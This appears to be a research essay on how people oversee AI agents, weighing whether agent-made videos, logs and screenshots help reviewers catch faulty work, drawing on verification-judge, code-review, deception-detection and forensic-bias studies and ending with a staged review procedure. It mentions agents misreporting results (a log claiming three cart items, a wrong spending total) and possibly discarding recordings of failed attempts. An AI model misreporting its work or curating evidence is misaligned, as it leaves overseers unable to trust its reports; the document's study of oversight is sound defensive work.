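An interactive display can lower people's trust in an AI system without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in an AI system's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it and their confidence did not change significantly. Someone who measured only trust might have concluded that the interface made people more careful.

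People can be confident in wrong judgments even when they see source material. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims with AI explanations, retrieved passages or both. When they were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence was higher with retrieved passages than with explanations alone, whether people were right or wrong.

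### When sound and pictures expose a fake

Richer evidence, such as video instead of a transcript, clearly helps people judge whether a recording is genuine. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, showed people real speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump alongside deepfakes, in which software had altered the speaker's lips to match invented words. Actors imitated the politicians' voices in one experiment, and software generated them in a later one.

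| Channel | Correct, with actors' voices | Correct, with generated voices |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Sound only | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

People who had only a transcript did little better than guessing, because it left out the flaws in sound and picture that gave the fakes away. Fakes with generated voices were harder to detect than fakes with actors' voices. Part of that drop in accuracy may have occurred because participants in the earlier experiment, which used actors, learned after each speech whether they had been right.

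People miss most fakes when nobody asks about them. Groh and colleagues also asked people only to describe what came to mind after each speech. They voiced suspicion about 32% of the fake videos, 13% of the fake sound recordings and 7% of the fake transcripts. They voiced suspicion about fewer than 10% of the real speeches in each format, so video improved detection even without a prompt.

In another of their experiments, footage made people more inclined to believe that a voice was real, but no better at telling which voices were. Participants watched or listened to real speeches, some with an actor's voice in place of the politician's, and tried to tell which voices were an actor's. They recognised the actor about 85% of the time from sound alone and 75% of the time with real footage, but they were also less likely to mistake a politician's real voice for an actor's when they saw the footage.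 These rates give a d', a measure of how well people tell the two apart, of about 1.7 both with and without footage.

In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people listened for artificial speech in English or Mandarin and spotted 73% of it. Listening to examples beforehand helped only slightly. These figures are for older technology, and Mai and colleagues expected detection to become harder as speech generators improved, because developers try to remove the flaws that listeners rely on.

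Detecting a fake is also a different task from judging what a speaker says. A perfect detector would pass a genuine video of a politician lying. It would not help an overseer who already knows the voice is artificial and wants to know whether the answer is right.

### What a generated voice can reveal

The older research on lie detection studied people, whose voices and faces are weakly connected to what they know and feel. A generated voice or face need not be connected at all to the state of the system behind it, because developers choose how it sounds and looks. The consequences described below are inferences from that fact, and experiments have not yet established them.

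If a system sounds equally calm whether its answer is right or wrong, its calm voice has a likelihood ratio of 1, and an overseer should give it no weight. Ignoring it would be a small loss, since human tone is hardly diagnostic either. A bigger risk is that developers can supply the cues that people mistake for honesty. A pleasant face makes people seem honest whether or not they are, and developers can give a system one for every answer, right or wrong. They can also test many voices on users and keep the most popular. They can do this without intending to deceive anyone, since companies have commercial reasons to prefer a voice that customers like.

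The mixed results for avatars are a reason not to overstate how much a face increases trust in AI systems. If the effect were large, the experiments should have shown some sign of it by now, but several suggest a slight decrease in trust. However, they used only a few avatars, and a company with millions of users could test far more.

In some systems, the voice might also reflect the model's uncertainty by accident, for example if one network produces both the answer and the speech. Someone would have to measure that link for each system, and retraining the model could remove it. Developers could instead create the link on purpose by making the voice hesitate when the model's internal probability for its answer is low. Results for written expressions of doubt suggest that this could improve people's judgments, though showing the probability as a number might work just as well.

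### Tests on people who oversee AI agents

Researchers have begun to directly test people who oversee AI agents, but no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned them text, speech or video about the same agent's work and measured both their confidence and their accuracy. The existing studies vary the kind of error or the design of the display.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed a set of checks, or code with a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily found the faults when a check failed, but they often missed the defects that the checks did not catch and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or never produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, and others saw such evidence but misread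 it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. The agent's standard display combined a written log with screenshots and a live view of the browser. In the first study, one participant was helping the agent order a pizza. The participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, even though the browser correctly showed only two.

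The researchers then compared three summaries of the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The most successful summary set out what the task required, and the researchers built a new interface around that idea. In the last study, participants found errors faster with this interface (effect size 0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). Among participants who missed an error, those using the new interface were more confident that the agent was right than those using the old display (0.85).

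With 12 participants, these estimates are very uncertain, and a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. The interface also made checking quicker, which helps if reviewers use the saved time to examine more of the agent's work. But if they stop as soon as they feel sure, the extra confidence will make them stop too early when they have missed something.

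## AI agents that demonstrate their own work

Agents that write software now often send reviewers a video of the result along with the code. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, gave its cloud agents this ability in February 2026. Each agent works on its own remote computer and, according to Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use*, produces videos, screenshots and logs so that people can "quickly review" its changes. The agent attaches them to a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague usually reviews before merging it into the main program.

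In *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, Nelle and Robbins describe how Cursor uses these videos itself. One agent added links to a page about plugins, then recorded itself clicking on each component to check the links. Another spent 45 minutes going through Cursor's documentation site and listed the features it had tested. Autonomous agents create more than 30% of the pull requests that Cursor merges.

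Google (2025) launched a similar tool, Antigravity, with the advice "Verify with Artifacts, not logs". Artifacts include task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings. Google said they let users verify an agent's logic "at a glance" and provide "the necessary and sufficient context" for validating its work. Artifacts don't replace the code. According to Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, the agent produces a plan before it starts coding, a list of code changes while it works, and a walkthrough afterwards that explains the work and verifies the results.

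### Why reviewers want recordings

A film can reveal faults that are hard to see in code. A programmer might read a change to a page's layout without noticing that it pushes the payment button off the edge of a phone screen. The agent also has to run the program to film it, and Nelle and Robbins say that agents keep revising until they have validated their output. This should remove some faults before anyone reviews the change. But it also means reviewers learn less from a film of a working program, because nearly every change will come with one, including the bad changes.

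Reviewers are also short of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so the reduced review may have missed little, though reversals are a coarse measure because they leave out faults that nobody has noticed.

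The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source AI projects typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

Many reviewers would welcome better evidence that a change works. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who answered the question, 40% said pull requests lacked evidence of adequate testing at least half the time. Respondents were evenly split on whether this had become more or less common since AI began writing code. Many also felt pressure to review faster, and one developer said of colleagues who submit changes that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

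Another developer described an AI-written change that fixed the problem it targeted but would have damaged how people view their mail almost all the time. The team noticed this only after accepting the change. A video of the repaired feature would probably have looked fine.

Whether films help overall depends on what reviewers would otherwise have done. Suppose careful reading exposes half of all faulty changes and a film exposes a tenth, independently of each other. If reviewers read 39% of changes carefully, they catch 19.5% of the faulty ones. If they also watch a film of every change, and still read a share b carefully, they catch

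10% + (90% × 50% × b).

This comes to almost 28% if b, the share of changes that reviewers read carefully, stays at 39%. If the films lead reviewers to read only 21% of changes carefully, they catch 19.5%, the same as before, and if they stop reading altogether, they catch 10%. The 39% and 21% match the shares of pull requests with written comments in the study by He and colleagues, but a comment is only a rough sign of careful reading, and nobody has shown that films caused the drop in comments in that study.

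Cursor encourages people to watch the agent's video before reading its code. In the forum version of *Cloud Agents with Computer Use*, the company told users they could validate an agent's work "before diving into the diff" (the list of changed lines) and "review in seconds". One user who liked the feature was almost tempted to review the code but was "not sure if I will really go and check".

### What a film of a checkout page establishes

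Suppose an online shop asks an agent to add discount codes to its checkout page. The first code takes $5 off an order and works once per customer. The agent sends a short video in which a customer puts a $40 lamp in the basket and enters the code. The total drops to $35 and a confirmation page appears.

If the recording is genuine, the program ran, accepted the discount code and displayed the right total at least once. The reviewer wants to know whether discount codes work in general, and has to make several more assumptions to conclude that from the recording.

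| Assumption | How it could be false | What would reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's records match the screen | The page shows $35, but the server stores an order for $40 and charges that amount | The order database and the payment company's records |
| Other inputs work | The program takes ¥5 off a ¥6,000 lamp, when $5 is worth about ¥750 | A purchase in yen |
| The program works from other starting points | It never marks the code as used, so the customer gets $5 off every order | A second purchase by the same customer |
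| Other paths work | The discount disappears if the customer goes back to change the basket | A purchase with a change of mind |
| The film shows the final version | The agent changed the program after filming | A test of the version that the shop will use |

The film would look the same with any or all of these faults, but checking the order database would immediately expose the first.

Cursor's own examples include these gaps. The agent that added links to the plugin page had to bypass a switch that kept the page hidden. After testing, it restored the switch. It also merged its work with other changes to the program and resolved the conflicts. These steps are normal practice, but they mean the submitted version probably differed slightly from the one in the video.

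Another agent wrote a label that reports how many errors an automatic checker found in a file. It was supposed to display "No linter errors" or "Found N errors". The agent tested one file with several errors and one with none, so its tests don't show whether a file with a single error gets the ungrammatical label "Found 1 errors". That fault would be trivial, but a similar gap in testing, such as a missing test for yen, could cost the shop money.

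If a fault affects 10% of purchases, a film of one randomly chosen purchase will miss it 90% of the time, and a tester would need 22 random purchases to have a 90% chance of exposing it. An agent's demonstration is probably worse than a random one at exposing such faults, because it tends to follow the simplest route through the program, which the agent is most likely to have got right.

This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, though it could also discard recordings of failed attempts, like the manufacturer that films ten attempts and sends one.

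A video can be much stronger evidence when the claim is only that something can happen, as with the robot and the difficult parcel. Nelle and Robbins describe an agent that investigated a security flaw by building a web page that exploited it, then recorded the page stealing text from the computer's clipboard. If the setup was realistic, one successful theft is enough to show that the flaw exists.

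### When the final screen is wrong

Researchers studying how to check agents' claims have mostly tested automated judges, usually AI models that decide whether an agent completed a task. People might do better or worse with the same evidence, but these tests can still show which evidence reveals whether the agent succeeded.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a judge that can inspect a computer after an agent has finished using it. In one test, an agent had to record one video on a phone and recorded three. Two simpler judges passed the run, one that saw only the final screenshot and one that wrote a program to check the phone. *VeriCUA* looked in the phone's media store, found the extra clips and rejected the run. The second simpler judge also had access to the phone, so access isn't enough if a judge checks the wrong thing. This one may have checked only that a new video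 existed.

Earlier frames can also show that a convincing ending is wrong. One agent had to choose a nearby park, and two of three other judges passed its answer, which read well. A map from 18 steps before the end showed a closer park. In another run, on a desktop computer, every other judge passed the finished export, although a preview frame showed text at the top that should have been in the centre.

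Hidden records sometimes count in an agent's favour. One agent put a music queue in the right order, and the player's database confirmed it, but both simpler judges marked its attempt as a failure.

Sun and colleagues tested their judge on Android tasks with and without access to stored records. When it could inspect only what appeared on the screen, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs and declined to decide the rest. When it could also inspect files and databases, it reached a verdict on 82%. In each case, it wrongly passed three of 41 failed runs. Seeing only the screen didn't cause extra false approvals here, mainly because the judge could decline to give a verdict, which a hurried reviewer watching a well-made video may not do.

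The judge also labels evidence by its source. An agent's message that it has finished is "asserted" evidence, as is a frame from before the action took effect. Asserted evidence can help the judge decide where to look but can't establish success by itself. A file, a database entry or a frame from after the action can establish success. In the checkout example, the confirmation page is good evidence of what the customer saw, but not of what the shop charged.

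Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that screenshots can leave out files, settings and background processes, and that even human evaluators struggle to judge tasks involving these from the screen. Their AI judge starts with the final screenshot, looks at earlier ones if necessary, and operates the computer itself only when the screenshots don't settle the question.

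Cui and colleagues argue that tasks are often easier to verify than to do. An agent that buys a book has to find it, order it and pay, while a judge only has to open the order page. In their tests on desktop tasks, an AI model completed 55.9% of the tasks but was right 83.1% of the time when it judged whether a task had been done. The comparison makes judging look easier than it is, because a verdict has only two possible answers and guessing at random would be right half the time.

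### What people miss in full recordings

The most direct evidence about human judges comes from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Trained annotators judged 106 recorded runs of an agent that used websites. Each annotator saw the task, a list of requirements and the whole run, then decided whether the agent had succeeded. Afterwards the annotators saw an automated judge's verdict and reasoning and could change their decisions.

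The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues say the automated judge had identified failures that people initially missed. Some annotators may have deferred to it, so the true share of missed failures could be lower. Even so, a developer who watches a short video chosen by the agent is unlikely to notice more than these annotators, who had a full record, a list of requirements and no other task.

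The automated judge matches every screenshot to each requirement and then examines the most relevant ones, because the decisive moment in a long run can be brief. It wrongly passed 1% of failed runs in one set and 8% in another. An older judge that looked at all the screenshots at once wrongly passed 45% and 60%.

Part of that difference comes from the older judge's weaker AI model. With a newer model, the older judge's rates fell to 10% and 28%. The new judge's caution also led it to reject almost a third of the runs that people considered successful.

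### Checking each claim at its source

In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter procedure with a judge called SAURON. The judge must cite the exact location of the evidence for a claim before that claim can count towards a verdict. A separate step retrieves the evidence and rejects the claim if the evidence doesn't support it. In one example, an agent updated a household spending report and replied only that the task was done. The report listed total Amazon spending as $1,147, but the total in the account data the agent had retrieved was $1,832.48.

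Sanayei and colleagues then planted faults in 637 recorded runs and paired each with a clean version. The last column below gives d', calculated from the rounded rates.

| Judge | Evidence | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Agent's final response | 51% | 68% | −0.4 |
| Autorubric | Final response and full log | 84% | 13% | 2.1 |
| SAURON | Final response, full log and final state of the computer | 97% | 2% | 3.9 |

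A judge that read only the agent's own account did worse than chance. The full log helped a great deal, but even with it, Autorubric flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones when the fault was a save that silently failed. The log shows the attempt to save, but someone has to look at the stored file to find out whether it worked. SAURON caught every such failure without a false alarm.

Strict checking of claims helped the judge less than the choice of evidence did. On a smaller set of cases, the judge's F1 score (a measure of how well it finds unmet requirements, with a maximum of 1) was 0.96. The score fell by 0.15 without the log and by 0.03 without the separate check on claims. All the planted faults were in runs by one AI model doing personal-assistant tasks, so results may differ for other kinds of work.

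This suggests that a link to the order record may be the most useful thing to give a human reviewer along with a film, provided the reviewer opens it.

### Letting the reviewer steer

A film or a tour is an agent-steered demonstration, because the agent chooses what to do on screen. In a reviewer-steered demonstration, the reviewer chooses the inputs and where to look. Cursor offers both. According to its *Capabilities* documentation, the agent attaches films to a pull request, and the reviewer can also take over the agent's remote computer to try the software.

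The difference matters even if the reviewer tries only one extra case. Suppose that 80 out of 100 discount features are sound, and that the agent's film of a purchase in dollars exposes only one of the 20 faulty ones. A feature that works in the film then has an 81% chance of being sound, up from 80%. Suppose the reviewer also tries a purchase in yen, which is just as easy to watch but exposes 11 of the other 19 faulty features. A feature that passes both tests has a 91% chance of being sound.

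*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) is the best available test of something close to a demonstration steered by the reviewer. It presents an interface for checking agents that search the web. An AI model picks out the pages that led to the agent's answer. The interface opens them as live pages, with the agent's filters and search terms in place, and highlights the important parts in red. If an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit searched in Highland Park instead, the user can correct the location on the page and see the new results.

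Fourteen participants each checked eight of an agent's answers, half of which were wrong. They checked four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary display that showed the answer and links to its sources. Both displays included a log of the agent's steps. Participants could accept each answer or submit a corrected one.

| Measure | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when participants were correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
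| Effort, when participants were correct (out of 7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Correct when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Correct overall | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The savings in time and effort and the rise in confidence were statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not. The gain was four extra correct answers out of 56, two of them in cases where the agent was wrong. The true effect on accuracy could be a useful improvement or none at all.

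Participants therefore became clearly more confident but not clearly more accurate. This doesn't necessarily mean they were overconfident, because a rating out of 7 is not a probability, and people using the ordinary display may have been underconfident. The average confidence rating also combines right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how confident people were when they missed an error. With HANSEL, they still failed to give the correct answer in 9 of the 28 cases where the agent was wrong.

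Zhang and colleagues saw a risk that people would trust the evidence too much. Some participants used the live pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others mostly checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, then accepted the answer without examining whether those steps were correct. They resemble the people who accepted an agent's answer because it had followed a reasonable process.

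Reviewers only partly steer HANSEL, since an AI model chooses the pages where they start. The model missed about one in seven of the pages that human annotators marked as relevant. In half the cases where participants got the right answer with HANSEL, they never left the interface, so they would have had little chance of finding evidence that it had left out. With the ordinary display, they nearly always opened an outside browser and often repeated the agent's searches themselves, which was slower but more independent.

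The experiment also can't show that interaction caused the savings. HANSEL selected pages and highlighted evidence as well as making the pages live, and the experiment didn't test the same highlighted pages as still pictures. Participants knew a researcher was watching and that they were supposed to submit correct answers, so they may have checked more carefully than they would at work.

Letting reviewers control the demonstration helps only if they try something that could fail. Interviewers who chose their own questions learned little from the answers, and some people who tested a coding agent's work ran checks that could not have exposed the fault. Similarly, a reviewer who takes over the agent's computer and buys the same $40 lamp learns little more than they would from watching the film.

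The agent's computer may also be set up in ways the reviewer doesn't see, such as with a test account, a few convenient products or a pretend payment service. Several users on Cursor's forum asked how an agent could demonstrate their software without the right passwords and a database. One suggested giving it a prepared database with a test account. That would get the program running, but if the database contained only new customers and dollar prices, even a reviewer with full control would miss two of the checkout faults. To find them, the reviewer needs a fresh copy of the final version, with a returning customer and a price in yen.

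## Review procedures that limit the pull of impressions

A reviewer who has just watched a recording of a smooth purchase in dollars may not think of trying one in yen. Such cases are easier to think of before watching, when the reviewer has not yet got the impression that everything works. Employers, forensic scientists and psychologists have tried procedures that settle in advance what people look for, what they see first or how they decide. Few researchers have tested these procedures on people who oversee AI agents, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

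### Setting the questions in advance

A structured interview limits interviewers' freedom to find meaning in almost any answer. Before meeting applicants, the employer works out what the job requires, writes questions about it and describes what a good or poor answer would contain. Interviewers ask everyone the same questions and rate each answer against the descriptions. In a 2022 reanalysis of earlier research, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated the correlation between interview ratings and job performance at .42 for structured interviews and .19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews take more time to prepare, and interviewers can't freely pursue a surprising answer.

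The owner of the online shop could likewise write down what the discount code must do before the agent starts work, for example that the shop must charge the total the customer sees and refuse a second use of the code. But a list of requirements doesn't ensure that people notice failures. The annotators who judged recordings of a web agent had such a list and still seem to have missed some failures, and the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built around a task's requirements barely improved accuracy.

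It would probably help to write next to each requirement what would count as a failure and where to look for it. A reviewer given "The payment company's record shows a charge other than $35" knows which record to check, whereas one given "The discount doesn't work" can decide what counts as not working after watching the film.

### What to look at first

A fingerprint examiner who studies a suspect's print first may then see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. Sequential unmasking prevents this by making the examiner analyse the crime-scene print and record its features before seeing the suspect's. According to *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), the FBI laboratory moved towards this approach partly because it had mistakenly matched the fingerprint of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An official inquiry found that circular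 reasoning had contributed to the mistake.

LSU-E, an expanded version of the method, applies to any expert who has to combine several kinds of evidence. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) that experts should leave out irrelevant information, start with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them, and document what they knew at each stage. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a worksheet for doing this in real cases.

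The evidence that order alone protects people is weak. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) sent autopsy photographs from four cases, each with a single gunshot wound, to 252 people involved in death investigation. They also sent a story and scene photographs designed to suggest either suicide or homicide. Participants ruled on the manner of death after seeing the first kind of evidence and again after seeing the second.

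When the story suggested suicide, participants made 153 final rulings of suicide and 25 of homicide. When it suggested homicide, they made 10 of suicide and 181 of homicide, although the autopsy photographs were the same. Seeing the autopsy first did not prevent this. Participants changed 45% of their rulings when the story came second, compared with 16% when the autopsy came second. (Many participants left questions unanswered, so these percentages are rough.)

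Changing a ruling because of the story could be reasonable, since a witness's account may show who fired the gun when the wound can't, as is often the case. Anyone who read both rulings could see how much the final one depended on the story, which a single ruling at the end would have hidden.

In *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2024), sequencing case information did not protect people from bias when they assessed the risk offenders posed. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who helped develop LSU-E, replied that the study's picture of the method was too pessimistic. Oberlader and Verschuere still call LSU-E promising and note that they tested only one core part of it.

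Recording an early judgment can also do harm. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict and then tended to stick to it at the end. An early probability, such as 80%, may be easier to revise than an early verdict, but the experiment did not test that.

### Scoring each source and combining the scores by rule

Even people who look at the right evidence tend to weigh it differently from one case to the next. Mechanical combination removes this inconsistency by having someone rate each source separately, then using a fixed formula to turn the ratings into a prediction. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued for this method in 1954, after finding that formulas predicted at least as well as clinicians in nearly all the studies then available. In a 2013 meta-analysis of hiring and admissions decisions, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found that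 mechanical combination improved predictions of job performance by more than 50% over expert judgment based on the same information.

Even a simple formula can help. In lie detection, using the same cues consistently would help far more than weighting them better. A formula also gives no weight to an irrelevant impression unless someone includes it.

People don't much like such rules. In a preregistered experiment by Niessen, Kausel and Neumann, people who predicted performance found narrative information more informative than scores, were more willing to use it and gave it somewhat more weight. This did not make them measurably less accurate or more confident. People were also more willing to use scores they had produced themselves than scores from someone else. That suggests a compromise in which reviewers rate the evidence and the formula combines their ratings.

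Hiring formulas usually add up scores, because an applicant's strengths can make up for weaknesses. Software often needs a stricter rule that rejects the work if any essential requirement fails. A checkout page that looks perfect but charges the wrong amount is unacceptable, yet averaging its scores would let its appearance make up for the wrong charge. Reviewers will sometimes notice a serious problem that no requirement covers, so they should be able to overrule an acceptance if they write down the specific fact that justifies doing so.

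### Relying on one good cue

Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, ran nine experiments on detecting lies by using one good cue and ignoring the rest. People who judged statements however they liked did no better than chance, while those who rated only how detailed each statement was gave clearly higher ratings to true ones.

In the most practical experiment, four interviewers questioned 44 people about what they had just been doing, rated the detail in each account from 0 to 10, and believed anyone who scored at least 6. They were right about 91% of the honest people and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. These rates give a d' of about 1.8, far higher than in the average lie-detection experiment. But the experiment had only four interviewers and no comparison group that used other methods.

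The cue has to be a good one, because people who rated how much speakers avoided eye contact could barely separate lies from truths. Verschuere and colleagues also compared detail alone with four cues that included detail. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) repeated the comparison with 549 people.

| Experiment | Detail only | Four cues |
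|---|---|---|
| Original, no fixed cut-off | 58.9% | 54.3% |
| Original, fixed cut-off | 66.4% | 59.1% |
| Replication, no fixed cut-off | 62.4% | 64.2% |
| Replication, fixed cut-off | 67.0% | 64.2% |

In the replication, attending to one cue helped only when people also had a fixed cut-off for turning their rating into a verdict, and then by less than three percentage points. Part of the method's success may therefore come from the cut-off, which makes people consistent, as a formula would.

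Video can still make the detail rule less accurate. *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* (Lob, Chakir and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments. In the first, people who used the rule were right 61% of the time and others 53%, with no clear difference between reading the statements and watching them. The other two experiments included misleading videos, in which honest people tended to look away and liars tended to look at the interviewer. People who used the rule judged 84% and 79% of the ordinary videos correctly in these two experiments, but only 60% and 68% of the misleading ones. In the last experiment, people without the rule judged only 39% of the misleading videos correctly.

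Participants nearly always applied the cut-off as instructed, so if the speakers' gaze misled them, it must have changed how detailed the accounts seemed. Some of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because detail was a weaker cue in the misleading videos to begin with. According to their interviewers, the liars in those videos gave more detailed accounts than the liars in the ordinary ones.

A cue that works in one setting can fail in another. Dando, Sandham and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, showed 217 native Arabic speakers one of two interviews, one truthful and one deceptive. Among those who watched the deceptive interview, 23% of those told to use detail judged it correctly, compared with 43% of those not given that instruction. Because there was only one liar, this result may reflect only that he gave a detailed account. Verschuere and colleagues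 warn that their own results apply to accounts of past events, and that liars with more at stake may add detail on purpose.

Detail would be a particularly bad cue for judging an AI system, because the system can produce as much of it as anyone wants. People trust longer AI explanations more without becoming better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The search for one highly diagnostic check, with a fixed rule for interpreting the result, is the part of the method worth copying. For the discount code, that check might be looking up the amount in the payment company's records.

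### Taking the choice of demonstration away from the agent

Reviewers can avoid relying on film picked by the agent if someone else chooses what they see, or if it is selected at random. No trial seems to have measured how much this helps human reviewers, but calculations suggest that it could.

The manufacturer's best film out of ten justified only 51% confidence in its robot. If the manufacturer has to hand over all ten films and the buyer watches one at random, a success justifies 75% confidence, as it would if the manufacturer had filmed only once. If the buyer watches three random films and all show successes, the likelihood ratio is 27, which justifies 96% confidence.

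This works only if the manufacturer can't delete films first. A reported number of attempts is of little use unless someone can check it, so the agent's computer should keep a log that the agent can't edit. An agent may have a good reason to film again after a failed attempt, such as having fixed a fault, so the log should also show which version of the program each attempt used.

The reviewer can also draw test cases at random. Suppose the shop lists 20 kinds of purchase and the discount fails for four of them. Three random purchases have a 51% chance of including a failure, and five have a 72% chance. If the reviewer draws them after the agent has submitted its work, the agent can't prepare for only those cases. Random cases shouldn't replace chosen ones, so a reviewer who suspects a problem with yen should still test a purchase in yen.

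### Keeping reviewers apart

A second opinion is less useful if the person giving it already knows the first opinion. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) describes the only study of how this affects firearms examinations. The odds that a second examiner disagreed with the first were five times as high when the second did not know the first one's conclusion. Knowledge of that conclusion influenced second examiners more when the first examiner had higher status. More disagreement doesn't prove that the second examiners were more accurate, but examiners who mostly repeat earlier conclusions will correct few errors.

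Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of faulty changes. If they work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 16%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and follows it half the time, both miss 28%. The second reviewer then catches half as many of the faulty changes that the first one missed, even though two approvals look just as reassuring as before.

Giving each reviewer a different channel should make their mistakes less alike. One could examine the code and the order records while the other uses the page and watches the film. But a second reviewer adds a salary and sends more sound changes back for more work. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of sound changes, and either can block a change, 19% of sound changes go back. A written report and a film may also repeat the same mistake if both come from the agent, like the car verdicts that one model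 drew from photographs and specifications.

### Answering before the AI does

Advice can change how evidence looks. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), people compared a culprit's face with three candidates' faces. They thought a candidate looked more like the culprit when they believed software had found a closer match, although the researchers had assigned the match scores at random. All the candidates were innocent, but 74% of participants identified one of them as the culprit.

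If people record their own answer before seeing the advice, they at least have something to compare it with. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's suggestions about healthier meals. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing people the suggestions and explanations alone. But people liked the most effective designs least.

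Committing to a judgment early can also make people resist good advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from AI. Those who first recorded a provisional reading were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They didn't take longer over each case, so the procedure may add little time. Like the car buyers' displays, recording a reading first may change how much people rely on the AI more than it improves their ability to tell good advice from bad.

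Asking people to explain what they already know may also help. In *Tell me something I don't know*, Kleinberg and Marsh asked questions about preventing and managing diabetes. Among people without the disease, seeing a correct diagram of causes and effects lowered accuracy from 75% to 60%. Those who first had to explain how diabetes develops and how people manage it scored 71% with the diagram, which was still no better than having no diagram. Explaining first did not help people who had diabetes, perhaps because they were surer of what they knew, and it might fail to help experienced reviewers for the same reason.

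### Warnings and training

Just telling people about the problem rarely works well. Warnings did not stop camera angle from affecting how voluntary a confession seemed. *Bias is persistent* cites a meta-analysis of 48 tests with 8,474 participants, in which evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even after they were told to ignore it.

Brief training has a mixed record. In *Veracity Judgments Based on Complications* (2024), people learned to spot complications, which are events that make a story less straightforward, such as a missed train. They judged veracity no more accurately than untrained people and found only 29% of the complications in the transcripts. Bogaard and colleagues found that people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were slightly better at recognising true accounts but no better at recognising lies. The hour of training in the forecasting tournament did reduce overconfidence,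 but it taught people a way of working and gave them feedback on a test.

Reviewers could get such feedback from cases with known answers. Forensic scientists have tried this by mixing known non-matching prints into an examiner's comparisons, like the fillers in a lineup. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) found that mock examiners made fewer false matches to innocent suspects with fillers than with the standard method, but that neither method was better overall. One advantage of fillers is that they show how often each examiner is wrong, and planted faults could do the same for software reviewers.

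### One review from claim to decision

The shop could combine these safeguards as follows. Each confidence figure is the probability that a feature is sound if it has passed every check so far. The figures assume that 80 of every 100 such features are sound and that no sound feature fails a check. Of the 20 faulty features, the records expose eight, the test purchases another seven, the film and live page one, and the AI judge one.

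| Step | What happens | Justified confidence | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Criteria | Before the agent starts, the owner lists the requirements and what would count as failure | 80% | Hiring; small tests with AI agents |
| 2. Claim | The agent makes one short claim per requirement, says where the evidence is and submits a log of all attempts | 80% | Automated judges of agents, for links to evidence; none for the log |
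| 3. Records | The first reviewer checks the order database and the payment records | 87% | Automated judges of agents; forensic science, with mixed results, for the order |
| 4. Purchases | The same reviewer tries chosen and random purchases on a fresh copy of the final version | 94% | One small test with web agents, for letting users steer; only theory for random choice |
| 5. Film and live page | A second reviewer, who doesn't know the first one's verdict, uses the page and then watches the film | 95% | Firearms examination |
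| 6. AI advice | Both reviewers see an AI judge's verdict after recording their own | 96% | Tests of AI advice on meals and X-rays |
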